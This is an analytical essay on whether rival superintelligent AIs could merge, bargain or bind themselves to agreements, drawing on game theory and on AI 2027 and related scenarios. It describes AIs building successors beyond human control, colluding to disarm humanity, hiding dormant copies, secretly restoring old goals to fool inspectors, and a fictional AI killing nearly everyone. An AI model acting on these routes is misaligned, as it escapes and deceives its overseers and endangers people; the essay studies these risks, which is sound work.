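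MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Critch was then a research fellow, presented his result as a possible way for rival human developers to share one AI rather than race to build separate ones. Desai, Critch and Russell later published a version of the result at a leading machine-learning conference, in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (2018), and tested a simple agent of this kind in a simple environment. Nobody has tried it on anything close to a superintelligence. The model also assumes a clean boundary between the agent and the world, so it does not cover a successor that others might copy or simulate.

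### AIs without a utility function

All of this mathematics starts from explicit utility functions, which trained neural networks do not have. Developers already "merge" neural networks by averaging their numerical weights, but this probably does not reliably produce an agent that pursues a combination of the original networks' goals.

*There are no coherence theorems*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, disputes a common argument that advanced AIs will end up acting as if they had utility functions anyway. As the post presents it, the argument relies on theorems said to show that any agent that cannot be described as maximising expected utility is liable to choose strategies that are worse for it than others it could have chosen. Sufficiently advanced AIs will not do that, the argument goes, so they can be described as utility maximisers. The post argues that no such theorems exist.

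Even if the argument succeeded, it would not show that AIs could merge, because an AI whose behavior fits some utility function may not contain a function that it could extract, show to a partner and multiply by a weight such as 0.6.

Defenders reply that two AIs might be able to merge without writing their goals down, if each could isolate the part of its network that evaluates outcomes. The successor could then run both parts and maximise a weighted average of their outputs. Defenders also argue that AIs which improve themselves have reasons to make their goals explicit and stable, because this protects them from manipulation and from gradual changes in what they want, and would help them coordinate. They add that AIs unable to separate their goals from the rest of their minds might lose out to similar AIs with that ability.

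The most modest reply does without utility functions. Two AIs could negotiate over the character of a successor and build one that both found acceptable, much as the drafters of a constitution do. This is plausible, but the result would no longer be guaranteed to be efficient, and neither side could state exactly what it was getting, which would make the agreement harder to verify.

If these replies are right, mergers favour AIs with simple goals. A paperclip maximiser can state its goal in one line and check whether the merged successor shares it. An AI that cares about human welfare in all its detail would find both much harder, so friendly AIs may struggle to join mergers.

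### Whether the AIs could align their successor

For a merger to work, the AIs would have to build a successor that reliably pursues a chosen goal, which means solving the alignment problem. The argument for coordination concerns AIs whose makers failed to solve that problem.

In AI 2027, a scenario by the AI Futures Project about a race between American and Chinese developers, an AI called Agent-4 wants to build a successor that serves Agent-4 rather than the fictional American company that made it. Agent-4 has the equivalent of 300,000 superhuman researchers working at 60 times human speed, but like a human, it has many conflicting drives and must decide which are its real goals. It postpones most of these decisions and gives the successor, Agent-5, the single aim of making the world safe for Agent-4, so that Agent-4 can work out the details later.

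Two AIs that wanted to merge could not postpone the questions in this way. A successor told to keep A and B safe while they decided would need A and B to keep existing. It would be only a joint guard, and A and B would still have to divide the universe. Before they could confidently shut themselves down, they would have to know what they wanted and be sure that the successor wanted it too.

Defenders can answer that superintelligences would be far better alignment researchers than humans are, and could design a successor from scratch to be easy to check. They would also not need to be certain that the merger would work. In the running example, A expects 0.5 from war and 0.6 from a successful merger. If a failed merger would leave each AI with nothing, A should accept if it is more than 83 per cent confident of success. B, which expects 0.3 from war and 0.4 from a successful merger, would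 need to be more than 75 per cent confident. Those are demanding requirements for an irreversible step, but a superintelligence might meet them. Both AIs could also keep a truce until their understanding improved.

### AIs that humans can correct

Many safety researchers want AIs to be corrigible, meaning that they let humans shut them down or change how they work, and do not build successors that escape this control. In *Strategic implications*, Dai argued that a corrigible AI seemingly could not merge with one that was not corrigible, or that was corrigible in a different way.

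The obstacle is whether humans could correct the successor. Suppose A is corrigible and B is not. If humans can correct the successor, they can shut it down or rewrite its goals right after the merger, so B's share depends on their goodwill. B has no reason to accept that. If humans cannot correct the successor, A has helped put its own resources beyond human control, which a corrigible AI is not supposed to do. Two corrigible AIs that answer to different companies face a similar problem, because each company could undo what the successor did for the other.

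Dai presented this as bad news for safety. He thought the ability to coordinate would probably be an important part of an AI's competitiveness, so a safety method meant to keep AIs competitive would have to preserve it. In a group of ten equally strong AIs, three might be corrigible and answer to three different companies. If the other seven merged, the resulting agent would have 70 per cent of the power and the three would have 10 per cent each. Developers who expected this would be tempted to make their own AIs less corrigible.

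The same obstacle can also protect people. If an AI cannot join a merger unless its overseers' control survives, other AIs cannot easily recruit it, which is what people who hope for a balance of power want. This works only if the corrigible AIs are strong enough together to resist the merged ones. An alliance would be enough for that, and each company could keep control of its own AI. Overseers could also approve an agreement themselves, although any lasting agreement would probably limit what they could later tell their AI to do.

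### Consensus-1

*AI 2027* also contains the best-known fictional example of an AI built jointly by rivals. In the ending where the race continues, the United States and China negotiate an apparent peace agreement in 2029 with the help of their AIs. The agreement is really a compromise between the two superintelligences, which serve neither country. The compromise produces a new AI, Consensus-1, which inherits the distorted values of both. In 2030, when the robot economy has begun to expand into the areas that people still occupy, Consensus-1 releases biological weapons and kills almost everyone.

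A follow-up from 2026, *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, uses the name Consensus-1 for a different arrangement. Two misaligned AIs, Agent-4 and the Chinese Deep-2, make a deal with Elara-3, which is loyal to the United States. They agree to leave Earth to Elara-3 and to divide the rest of space, with 50 per cent going to Deep-2, 25 per cent to Agent-4, and 25 per cent to Elara-3 and the people it serves. They design Consensus-1 to enforce both this division, which they keep secret from nearly everyone, and a public treaty on AI development. Elara-3 reports the plan to the White House, which accepts it.

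This Consensus-1 is an enforcer, and the three AIs go on existing with their own goals. They therefore don't have to combine those goals, and Elara-3 can stay with its overseers. But they still have to align Consensus-1 and make sure that nobody can overpower it. In the scenario, it runs on most of the world's AI chips, with new chips that can run nothing else. Making enough of the new chips takes nearly a year. Until then, the treaty depends on shutting down about 90 per cent of the computing power used for AI and cutting the fast connections between the remaining chips. Even after Consensus-1 is running, the AIs are only fairly sure that they have built the secret agreement into its goals.

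Both stories are fiction, and Consensus-1 works in them because the writers decided it would, so they are not evidence that rival AIs could build it. *AI 2027* compares guessing the strategy of such systems to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. The stories are more useful for showing how much the outcome depends on which AIs negotiate. Nearly everyone dies in the first, where no AI in the negotiation cares about people, but humanity survives with a quarter of space in the second, where one does.

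## Why bargaining over the terms can fail

AIs that want to merge must first decide how much each one's goals will count in the successor. In an example by DiGiovanni (2026), in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, two AIs negotiate over a successor's values by submitting programs to a server. One program demands 50 per cent and the other 80 per cent. No successor can satisfy both, and the second AI sets off a doomsday device. (CLR is the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that studies catastrophic conflict between AIs.)

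Neither AI in this story doubts that the other would keep an agreement. They fail because they never reach one.

### An opponent of unknown strength

When two AIs know each other's chances of winning a war, there is normally some split that both prefer to fighting. But one may not know which splits the other would accept.

Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 1, and each would lose 0.1 by fighting, whoever wins. B is either weak, with a 0.4 chance of winning, or strong, with a 0.7 chance. B knows which it is and A doesn't. War is worth 0.3 to a weak B and 0.6 to a strong one. A makes a single offer, and they fight if B refuses it.

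If A offers 0.6, B accepts whether it is weak or strong, and A keeps 0.4. If A offers 0.3, a weak B accepts and A keeps 0.7, but a strong B fights, which leaves A with an expected 0.2. If A considers both cases equally likely, it expects 0.45 from the low offer, so it makes that offer. Half the time the result is war, even though A and a strong B would both have preferred any split that gave B between 0.6 and 0.8. A does better with the low offer whenever it puts the chance of a strong B below 60 per cent.

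B cannot solve this by announcing that it is strong. A weak B would gain 0.3 if A believed the same announcement, so A has no reason to believe it.

### The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem

In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that, in a large class of cases, no bargaining procedure, whether a single offer or something more elaborate, can guarantee a deal whenever one would benefit both sides.

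In Myerson and Satterthwaite's model, a seller owns something it values at c and a buyer values it at v, so a trade is worthwhile when v is greater than c. Each knows only its own value and regards the other's as a random draw from a continuous range, independent of its own. The two ranges overlap, so neither can be sure that a trade would be worthwhile. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no procedure can produce a trade exactly when it is worthwhile if both parties take part willingly, both act in their own interest on what they privately know, and no outsider subsidises the deal.

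In the standard example, v and c are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The buyer writes down a bid and the seller an asking price. If the bid is at least as high as the asking price, they trade at the midpoint. The buyer gains by bidding less than v and the seller by asking for more than c, but each risks losing the trade by going too far. In one equilibrium, they balance these considerations as follows:

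- the buyer bids (2/3)v + 1/12;
- the seller asks for (2/3)c + 1/4.

The bid reaches the asking price only if the buyer's value, v, exceeds the seller's value, c, by at least 1/4. If v is 0.8 and c is 0.4, the buyer bids about 0.62, the seller asks for about 0.52, and they trade. If v is 0.6 and c is 0.4, the buyer bids about 0.48 and the seller asks for about 0.52, so they don't trade, even though a trade would have created a gain of 0.2.

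A trade is worthwhile half the time, but the parties trade only when v exceeds c by at least 1/4, which happens with probability (3/4)²/2, or 9/32. They therefore miss about 44 per cent of the worthwhile trades. These are the least valuable ones, so the parties still capture about 84 per cent of the possible expected gains (9/64 out of 1/6). Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no procedure captures more in this case.

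For AIs, the object might be a data centre or a region of space, and its value to each AI would depend on goals that the AI keeps to itself. Losing 16 per cent of the gains from trade would hardly matter to the coordination argument. Failure is more serious when the alternative to a deal is war, and uncertainty about strength can cause bargaining to fail there too. In the earlier example, any procedure that always kept the peace would have to give a weak B and a strong B the same share on average, because otherwise whichever type got less would imitate the other. A strong B needs 0.6, which leaves 0.4 for A. But if A puts the chance of a strong B at only 20 per cent, it expects 0.44 from going to war at once. Whenever A puts that chance below one-third, no procedure that relies on B's word can guarantee peace.

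These results already assume that the parties reason perfectly, so AIs cannot avoid the problem by bargaining more skillfully, only by having better information about each other. Skilled bargainers may even take more risks. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) mentions a 2017 experiment in which an agent trained by trial and error to negotiate reached agreement with humans less often than one trained to imitate people.

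### Proving one's strength

If B can prove how strong it is, the two sides avoid the war in the example. A strong B shows A its forces and receives an acceptable offer, so A infers that B is weak if it shows nothing. When there are many levels of strength, the strongest reveal themselves first. The next strongest then have a reason to distinguish themselves from those who stay silent, and the process continues down the levels. Economists call this unraveling, and under suitable conditions it reveals everyone's private information.

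DiGiovanni and Clifton describe a case where unraveling fails. A country could prove its military strength by admitting inspectors, but they would also learn which of two sites is its weak point. Without that knowledge, its opponent would not risk a surprise attack, because the loss from attacking the wrong site would exceed the gain from attacking the right one. A strong country may therefore refuse inspection and end up in a war that inspection would have prevented. A superintelligence that showed its code to a rival could face the same danger if the code contained military secrets or an exploitable flaw.

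DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution is to make disclosure conditional. Each AI submits a program that reveals its private information only to programs that will reveal theirs and carry out the agreed settlement. If another program deviates, the rest punish it without revealing anything to it. They prove that every efficient outcome can then be an equilibrium, as long as each player gets at least what it could secure against the others' punishment. The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem no longer applies, because the parties can verify one another's information.

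They also show how to build such programs by extending Oesterheld's method, in which a program occasionally cooperates without checking. A player that deviates can exploit those occasions, but its gain is at most ((1 − ε)⁻² − 1) times the highest payoff in the game, where ε is the probability used in the unconditional steps. If ε is 0.01, the gain is at most about 2 per cent of that payoff.

A practical obstacle is that an AI could read secrets in a rival's code before deciding whether to deal. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that each AI put a copy of itself into a sealed box, where the copies could fully inspect one another and report only what the original AIs had agreed to release. If a copy tried to send out anything else, the box would delete its contents, but the AIs would still have to trust the box. DiGiovanni and Clifton also doubt that independently trained neural networks could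 understand one another's commitments unless their developers had coordinated on this beforehand. They present their framework as an ideal that no current institution or AI system meets.

### Two standards of fairness

Even if each AI knows everything about the other's strength and goals, they still have to choose among the splits that both prefer to fighting. They could look for the fair one, but there are several theories of what makes a split fair.

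Suppose two AIs, A and B, have 100 galaxies to divide and get nothing if they fail to agree. A values every galaxy equally, while B values the first 50 equally and has no use for more. Each AI's utility is 1 at its best possible outcome.

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed choosing the division that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over what they would get without a deal. In 1975 Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed that each party should instead receive the same fraction of the largest gain it could get from a deal.

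| Solution | A's galaxies | B's galaxies | A's utility | B's utility | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 50 | 50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 66.7 | 33.3 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.44 |

B can defend the Nash solution by pointing out that if it had wanted all 100 galaxies, both methods would have given it 50. B can argue that it should not get fewer just because it has no use for galaxies it was never going to receive. A can reply that the Nash solution gives B everything it wants and A half of what it wants.

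Both solutions are efficient, treat the parties symmetrically and do not depend on the scale of their utilities. Under the Nash solution, removing options the parties would not have chosen never changes the result, which is the property B appeals to. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, a party never loses when the available deals improve in its favour. Among methods with the three shared properties, only the Nash solution has the first of these further properties and only the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution has the second, so no such method has both. A superintelligence could understand all of this and still be unable to prove that its rival's standard was mistaken.

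(When both AIs value every part of the prize equally, the two solutions agree. In the earlier example where war was worth 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B, both give A 0.6.)

Even AIs that accept the same solution may disagree about what would happen without a deal. If A in that example built a weapon that raised B's losses in a war from 0.1 to 0.3, war would be worth only 0.1 to B, and both solutions would give A 0.7. B could call this extortion and insist on the original baseline, while A could say it was only describing the situation. They could toss a coin to choose between two standards, which would help, but they would have to agree on the odds, and each would gain by starting from a more extreme standard.

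### Commitment races

The disagreement becomes dangerous if AIs can bind themselves to their demands. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) explains why they might do so too early. It starts from the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window wins, because the other must swerve or crash, but if both do this at the same moment, they crash.

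The same game can describe a negotiation. Suppose two equally strong AIs can each demand either 40 or 60 per cent of a prize. If both demand 40, they split the remainder equally. If both demand 60, they fight a war that reduces each AI's payoff by 0.2. The table gives A's payoff first.

| | B demands 40 per cent | B demands 60 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| **A demands 40 per cent** | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.4, 0.6 |
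| **A demands 60 per cent** | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.3, 0.3 |

If B learns that A has irrevocably committed to 60 per cent, B does best to accept 40. Each AI therefore wants to commit before the other does. But acting first is not enough, because the commitment can sway the other AI only if that AI learns of it before making its own. In DiGiovanni's version, two AIs each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent before either can verify what the other has done, and by the time they find out, neither can back down.

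This can happen even if both AIs are rational. With these payoffs, demanding 60 per cent is the better choice for an AI that thinks the other is more than 50 per cent likely to settle for 40. If war would leave both with nothing, that threshold rises to 80 per cent. A more destructive war therefore makes an AI less likely to demand 60, but two confident AIs could still both do so.

Kokotajlo applies this to fairness. Two AIs think briefly about game theory and then modify themselves to punish anyone who tries to bully them. One counts demanding more than the Nash solution as bullying, and the other counts demanding more than the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Many years later they meet and end up in all-out war. In the example with 100 galaxies, this would happen if A insisted on its 67 and B on its 50. (If each had instead adopted the standard that favours the other, they would have had about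 17 galaxies to spare.)

Kokotajlo argues that superintelligences might not see the disaster coming in time, because an AI has an incentive to commit before it has learned and thought as much as it should, and so may make its commitments while it is still less wise than it will become. People rarely end up in fights like this, but an AI could bind itself far more firmly than a person can by editing its own code, and could prove to others that it had done so. Kokotajlo is not certain that the problem is serious, and describes his claims as strong but weakly held.

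Yudkowsky has proposed a policy for dealing with agents that have a different idea of fairness. An AI that considers an equal split fair should sometimes accept a demand for more than half, but not often enough to make the demand profitable. In the game above, if A accepts B's demand for 60 per cent with probability 0.65 and fights otherwise, B expects 0.495, slightly less than the 0.5 it would get by asking for half. B then gains nothing by exaggerating what it considers fair. But if B sincerely believes that 60 per cent is fair and will not go lower, they fight 35 per cent of the time.

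A commenter on the CLR agenda likewise expected smart agents that follow logical decision theories to solve the problem without any special bargaining methods, because nobody gains by threatening an agent with the right policy. DiGiovanni answered that this is true of a threatener that knows about the policy, but one that committed itself earlier may have expected a different policy and can no longer back out.

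Bargaining can fail even when AIs can read each other's code. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) shows this with two AI assistants scheduling a meeting. The first assistant's principal prefers slot 1 and the second's prefers slot 2, but both would rather meet in slot 3 than not meet at all. Each assistant submits a program that can read the other's. Suppose each thinks the other will probably submit a program that holds out for its principal's preferred slot but gives way to any program that never yields. Each then does best to submit a program that never yields. The programs can read each other perfectly, but no meeting is scheduled because each assistant had to choose its program without knowing what the other would choose.

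### Making a clash less costly

AIs that cannot always avoid a clash might still agree in advance to clash in a less destructive way. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, introduced the idea of a safe Pareto improvement, a change to how agents bargain that leaves none of them worse off, however they would otherwise have bargained. The AIs could benefit from such a change without agreeing on what division is fair.

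One example is a simulated war. The AIs make the same demands they otherwise would, but if the demands conflict, they simulate the war and honour the result. In the game above, two AIs that both demand 60 per cent would each expect 0.5 instead of 0.3. Another example is a surrogate goal. An AI designs its successor to care about a new goal slightly more than about the AI's own, so that anyone who wants to threaten the successor threatens the new goal instead. Clifton mentions an AI that treats a threat to simulate clouds like a threat against something its overseers value. If negotiations fail and the other side carries out the threat, it only simulates some clouds.

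But making conflict less destructive can lead the parties to demand more. If a simulated war replaces the real one in the game above, an AI facing an opponent that demands 40 per cent gets 0.6 by demanding 60 and 0.5 by demanding 40. Against an opponent that demands 60, it gets 0.5 by demanding 60 and 0.4 by demanding 40. Both AIs would therefore demand 60. An AI that could have got 0.6 from a cautious rival might refuse to join a scheme that made the rival bolder. DiGiovanni argues that AIs will want assurance that joining will not change the other side's demands.

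DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé build such a safeguard into programs that renegotiate. Each program works out what would happen if both sides followed their original programs. If the result is wasteful and both propose the same improvement, they adopt it. Otherwise, they follow the original programs. The scheduling assistants could fall back on slot 3 in this way. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about what players believe, every player is willing to renegotiate at least far enough to secure the lowest payoff it gets in any efficient outcome.

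In the game with demands of 40 and 60 per cent, that floor is 0.4, which is better than the 0.3 from war. But if each AI could demand up to 70 per cent, the most that the other would concede rather than fight, the floor would be 0.3, no better than war. The result protects AIs from outcomes worse than complete surrender, such as the use of a doomsday device, but does not rule out an ordinary war.

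According to the 2026 agenda, the result still requires that the AIs commit independently of one another, do not expect the offer to make rivals who refuse to renegotiate bargain harder, and can verify how a rival's program would have acted in other circumstances. The AIs could also disagree over which improvement to use, which would bring back the problem of choosing a division. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) studies improvements based on promises whose violation others can detect only afterwards, which may require less of the parties than reading code in advance.

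*Boomerang protocol to dissolve some commitment races* makes the simpler proposal of a waiting period before any commitment becomes binding, so that each party can withdraw after seeing the others' commitments. It acknowledges that this would start new races and that further rules would be needed to control them. An AI known to withdraw whenever demands conflict also gives its rivals a reason to demand more, so it has a reason not to join the protocol.

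### Which failures would survive superintelligence

Clifton expects that many causes of war would disappear if AIs were very good at disclosing information and making binding commitments, but sees three reasons why they might not have or use those abilities. Early in their development, AIs may be able to start a destructive conflict before they can inspect one another or design trustworthy successors. An AI that could make itself more transparent might also fall behind its rivals while it did so. Finally, some limits on what AIs can learn about each other might be permanent. Rivals may never be sure how willing a vast AI civilisation is to fight if they can only find out by running a simulation that takes enormous resources.

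Even with better disclosure and stronger commitments, AIs could still make incompatible commitments, because some will have to commit without knowing what others have committed to, however capable they are. Clifton suggests that they could reduce the danger with a series of fallbacks, so that if their commitments clash at one level, they negotiate again at the next. He also warns that partial progress could make things worse, since an AI whose threats are more credible may make more of them.

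These arguments show that war between superintelligences is possible, but give little indication of how likely it is. DiGiovanni himself thinks advanced AIs will probably use safe Pareto improvements without human help. He worries that early AIs, or the people directing them, might make crude commitments that rule this out. Premise 3 of the coordination argument is that superintelligences can settle on terms, and the evidence better supports the claim that they usually can than the claim that they always can.

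The difference matters more as the number of AIs grows. Yudkowsky's example has 20 superintelligences, which form 190 pairs. If each pair independently had a 1 per cent chance of holding incompatible commitments, the chance of at least one clash would be about 85 per cent. The true figure could be much lower if the AIs negotiated as a group or the others mediated. But a clash between two of them could still start a war.

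### What a failed bargain would mean for humans

AIs that cannot agree may need allies. Suppose two equally matched AIs are about to fight, and human support would raise either one's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.6. An AI's chance would fall to 0.4 if humans supported its rival instead, so having them on its own side is worth a fifth of the prize. People could ask for far less than that and still be safe, if the winner gave them what it had promised.

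The history of the Great Lakes region in the eighteenth century suggests that such leverage lasts only while the powers compete. While France and Britain were rivals there, Native nations could bargain with both for trade goods and military support. After Britain conquered Canada, its commanders cut back the gifts that had sustained alliances with these nations, and in 1763 many of them went to war with Britain.

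The fighting could also kill the people whose support the AIs were seeking. A war between superintelligences might destroy power and food supplies, or use weapons that made the planet uninhabitable, even if neither side wanted to harm humans. Clifton points out that a conflict can be ruinous for people but do little harm to the AIs, and AIs that could survive such a war would have less reason to avoid it. DiGiovanni mentions a related problem for AIs that must ask humans before changing their goals. If a war between AIs had wiped out humanity, nobody would be left to approve a surrogate goal that could limit further harm.

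An AI that cares about people could put them in a different kind of danger, because its rivals would have a reason to take them hostage. Threatening humans would extract no concessions from a paperclip maximiser. Kokotajlo warns that people might come to wish they had built a paperclip maximiser instead of an AI that shared their values and kept getting into fights. Surrogate goals are partly an attempt to solve this by drawing threats towards something people would not mind losing.

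AIs that cannot agree on every term can still agree on some. For example, two AIs that cannot settle who gets which galaxies might agree to disarm humanity first and argue about the galaxies later. That bargain could be much easier to reach, because each AI would gain from it however the galaxies were eventually divided.

Human leverage over AIs is likely to coincide with the danger of conflict between AIs. According to Clifton, destructive conflict is especially plausible early on, before AIs can inspect one another or build successors they all trust. Human support is also worth most to AIs then, while people still run the power stations and chip factories.

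## Making an agreement hold

AIs that settle on terms still have to trust each other to keep them. Dai used an example to show why two sides might fight even if both could foresee the result of a war and agree to it without the damage. Countries A and B both know that A would win a war with probability 0.9 and that the war would cost each of them $1 trillion. They could avoid that cost by rolling a ten-sided die, with A taking over B on nine of the ten numbers. But if A loses the roll, nothing stops it from going to war anyway. B then stays independent only if it wins both the roll and the war, so its chance falls from 10 per cent to 1 per cent.

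If nobody can enforce the result, B may do better to fight at once. Fighting at once raises B's chance of survival by nine percentage points and costs it $0.9 trillion more on average, so it is worthwhile if B values its independence at more than $10 trillion. B could also surrender in return for compensation, but A could confiscate the payment after the takeover.

Dai thinks enforcement is usually a bigger obstacle to human cooperation than bargaining. For example, universities can easily enforce an agreement to reward researchers for publishing papers, but not one to reward them for working on the most important problems. Premise 4 of the coordination argument is that superintelligences would overcome this obstacle.

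### When one side is growing stronger

Agreements are especially fragile when one side expects to become more powerful. Suppose A and B are equally likely to win a war today, but A's chance will rise to 0.8 when its new chip factory opens. War lowers each side's expected share by 0.1, so B can expect 0.4 from fighting now. If B waits, A will expect 0.7 from war and accept no less in a settlement, which leaves B with at most 0.3. B therefore attacks now, although both sides would have preferred a lasting even split. A can prevent the war only by making a binding commitment to leave B at least 0.4 after the factory opens.

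*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) gives a general condition for such wars. Bargaining breaks down if the shift in power is larger than the bargaining surplus, which is what remains of the prize after each side gets as much as it could by fighting. In the example, each side could get 0.4 by fighting today, so the surplus is 0.2. The amount A could get by fighting later rises to 0.7, a shift of 0.3, so they fight. If A's chance of winning rose to 0.7 or less, the shift would be at most 0.2 and they could keep the peace.

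A might also compensate B in advance. In Powell's model, the two sides divide a stream of income, and A can hand over everything that arrives before the shift. In the example, this is enough to keep the peace if more than one-seventh of the total value arrives by then. This would be harder for superintelligences if nearly all of the value they were dividing lay in the distant future.

Powell traces two other causes of war to the same condition. One is an advantage to striking first. Suppose each of two equally matched AIs would win with probability 0.65 if it attacked first. A first strike is then worth 0.55 to each, and no split can give both that much. An AI that negotiates instead of attacking gives its rival the chance to strike first, which is a shift in power. The other cause is a dispute over a source of military strength, such as the Golan Heights in 1967. A state that gives up a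 mountain pass may be unable to resist the next demand, and an AI that gives up a large data centre could be in the same position.

Better information would not prevent these wars. Powell points out in *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict* that a quarter of civil wars last a decade or more, even though each side usually knows the other's strength well after a few years of fighting. Information can even lead to war. Britain made concessions to Hitler while it was unsure what he wanted, and decided to fight once it was confident it could not satisfy him.

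It is less clear how often power shifts quickly enough to cause a war. Powell acknowledges that the required shift seems very large, and that a side losing power can often offset part of the loss by spending more on arms. The best statistical evidence for his mechanism comes from American state politics. For example, when Democrats in state legislatures expected to lose control, they were more likely to pass laws that made their policies hard to undo. Powell accepts that this evidence has limited relevance where institutions are weak.

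Another argument is that visible shifts in power would never start. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, a post on the blog Political Violence at a Glance, describes work by Debs and Monteiro showing that if everyone can see a military build-up before it takes effect, the threat of attack deters it. War then requires some uncertainty about what the rising side is doing. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, asks why rising states do not limit their own future strength, as some have done by creating demilitarised zones or abandoning weapons programmes. In the example, A could dismantle enough of its chip factory to keep its chance of winning at 0.7. B would then have no reason to attack, if it could be sure that A had no other factory.

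### Ways for an AI to bind itself

Leskelä's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* surveys how advanced AIs might make their promises believable. It defines commitment ability as an agent's ability to give others the same picture of its future behaviour that it has itself.

The classic proposal is that AIs read one another's code, but Leskelä doubts that AIs built with present methods would be readable enough. Humans share an evolutionary history and are adapted to dealing with one another. Separately trained AIs might have much less in common, and could be worse than people at showing that they are honest. They might become more transparent later, because transparency would make others more willing to trade with them, but the earliest superintelligences would be the least able to make binding agreements. A modular AI might be easier to inspect piece by piece, but it could still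 use trustworthy modules for a dishonest purpose.

AIs that cannot tell whether one another's promises are sincere could pool their resources to build a far more capable arbitrator to judge them. The arbitrator would not need to punish anyone. Nobody knows how much more capable it would have to be, and even a large advantage may not be enough. Leskelä notes that years of effort to emulate the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons, have left most of their workings unexplained. The arbitrator would also have to become more capable as the AIs did, and could end up using more resources than their agreements were worth. It would use fewer if the AIs needed it only during their early dealings.

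Using existing trust takes fewer resources. If A and B share many components, and B and C have a long history together, A and C can deal with each other through B. But such links depend on how the AIs came about, and an intermediary that both sides rely on is well placed to charge them heavily or cheat them.

An AI can also set up a device too simple to misunderstand. The Soviet Union is thought to have had a system that could launch a nuclear retaliation based on sensor readings, with minimal human involvement. Such devices make threats believable, but they cannot carry out a complicated contract and may respond to a false alarm. Leskelä mentions that unusual weather has nearly caused mistaken launches of nuclear weapons. A clever AI might also arrange the surroundings so that the device never goes off.

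Delegation is a more flexible way to make an agreement hold. A company can instruct a manager to stay in a market regardless of profit, which leads competitors to expect a harder fight. An AI could similarly appoint a delegate that wanted to keep the agreement. But if the delegate were as complex as the AI that made it, other AIs might find its goals just as hard to check. The parties could train a delegate for one negotiation in full view of one another, but a more general agent would probably still have to carry out the resulting agreement.

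Reputation gives agents a reason to keep their word if they expect to meet again. It is unreliable among AIs competing for everything, because an AI that planned a final betrayal would keep every promise until then. Suppose an AI gains 0.01 from each honest deal and expects to make ten more. It would lose only 0.1 by cheating, which is too little to deter it from seizing half the universe. An AI might instead value honesty for its own sake, but it would still have to prove this to the others.

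Leskelä concludes that each of these methods has potentially serious drawbacks, but that AIs could combine them. She expects some pairs of AIs to find commitment much easier than others. This might produce several blocs instead of a single coalition, unless trust spread through intermediaries. She also thinks that promises to cooperate will be easier to prove than threats, because the target can refuse to examine evidence that a threat is genuine. Simple devices are the exception, since they suit destructive threats and need little explanation.

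### Hidden copies and changes of mind

Critics of the coordination argument point out that having a body makes it harder for a person to break an agreement, because people cannot easily hide from a government. An AI could copy itself to computers anywhere in the world, so punishing the copy that signed the agreement might achieve very little.

Defenders can answer that a copy needs computing power and electricity to do much harm, and these are harder to hide than a file. But a dormant copy needs only storage, so it could wait until the other side had disarmed and then take over machines the agreement had left unguarded.

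An AI's ability to modify itself can make agreements stronger or weaker. A could edit its own goals so that it wanted to keep its agreement with B, and it would then have no motive to reverse the edit. This is the most direct way for an AI to bind its future self, and if B could confirm the edit, A's growing strength would no longer be a danger. But Leskelä warns that an AI could secretly change something in its environment before making itself transparent. A might build a machine that would restore its old goals ten years later, and B could read all of A's code without learning about the machine.

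### Unification by treaty

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom discusses whether the powers in a multipolar outcome might unite by treaty. They would gain a great deal by avoiding wars and arms races and by colonising space without a wasteful scramble. But he warns that large gains do not guarantee an agreement, partly because treaties are hard to police. Two nuclear rivals might both prefer a world in which neither had the bomb, and still fail to disarm because each feared the other would keep a secret stockpile. Inspectors could reduce that fear, but they cost money and might steal secrets.

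Bostrom is unsure whether advanced technology would make inspection easier overall, because it would also provide new ways to hide things. Digital minds could design a weapon without leaving much physical trace. Even a perfect lie detector might fail, because a leader could order subordinates to break the treaty and hide this from her, then have her memory of the order erased. He suggests that this trick might be even easier for a machine. Regular tests for any intention to cheat would make the trick harder, as long as they began before anyone could plan it.

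The same chapter describes a second way a multipolar outcome could end, in which a further leap in technology gives one power a decisive advantage that it could use to rule the rest. To prevent this, a treaty would need an enforcer, perhaps a jointly built AI, that could stop any signatory from making such a leap in secret. That enforcer would have much of the power of a singleton, as Bostrom defines it, so a treaty that removed the need for trust would come close to creating a single power. Under a weaker treaty, the signatories would have to keep watching one another.

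### What cryptography can prove

Cryptography might let AIs inspect one another without giving away secrets. In a zero-knowledge proof, one party convinces another that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

1. The AI publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of its weights. It cannot feasibly find different weights that match the fingerprint.
2. Each time it produces an output, it also produces a short proof that the output comes from running the fingerprinted weights on a particular input.
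3. The other party checks the proof without seeing the weights.

Sun, Stephenson and colleagues reported in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (2023) that such methods could handle networks the size of GPT-2, a 2019 language model that was already small by 2023, but added 10 to 20 times the normal running time. They saw plenty of room for faster software and hardware.

A proof of this kind shows which network produced a given output, which an AI could not establish just by showing its code. It does not show how the network will respond to new inputs, whether the AI is running another network elsewhere, or whether the fingerprinted network controls the AI's weapons. The AIs could build weapons that obeyed only orders with a valid proof attached, but someone would still have to inspect the weapons.

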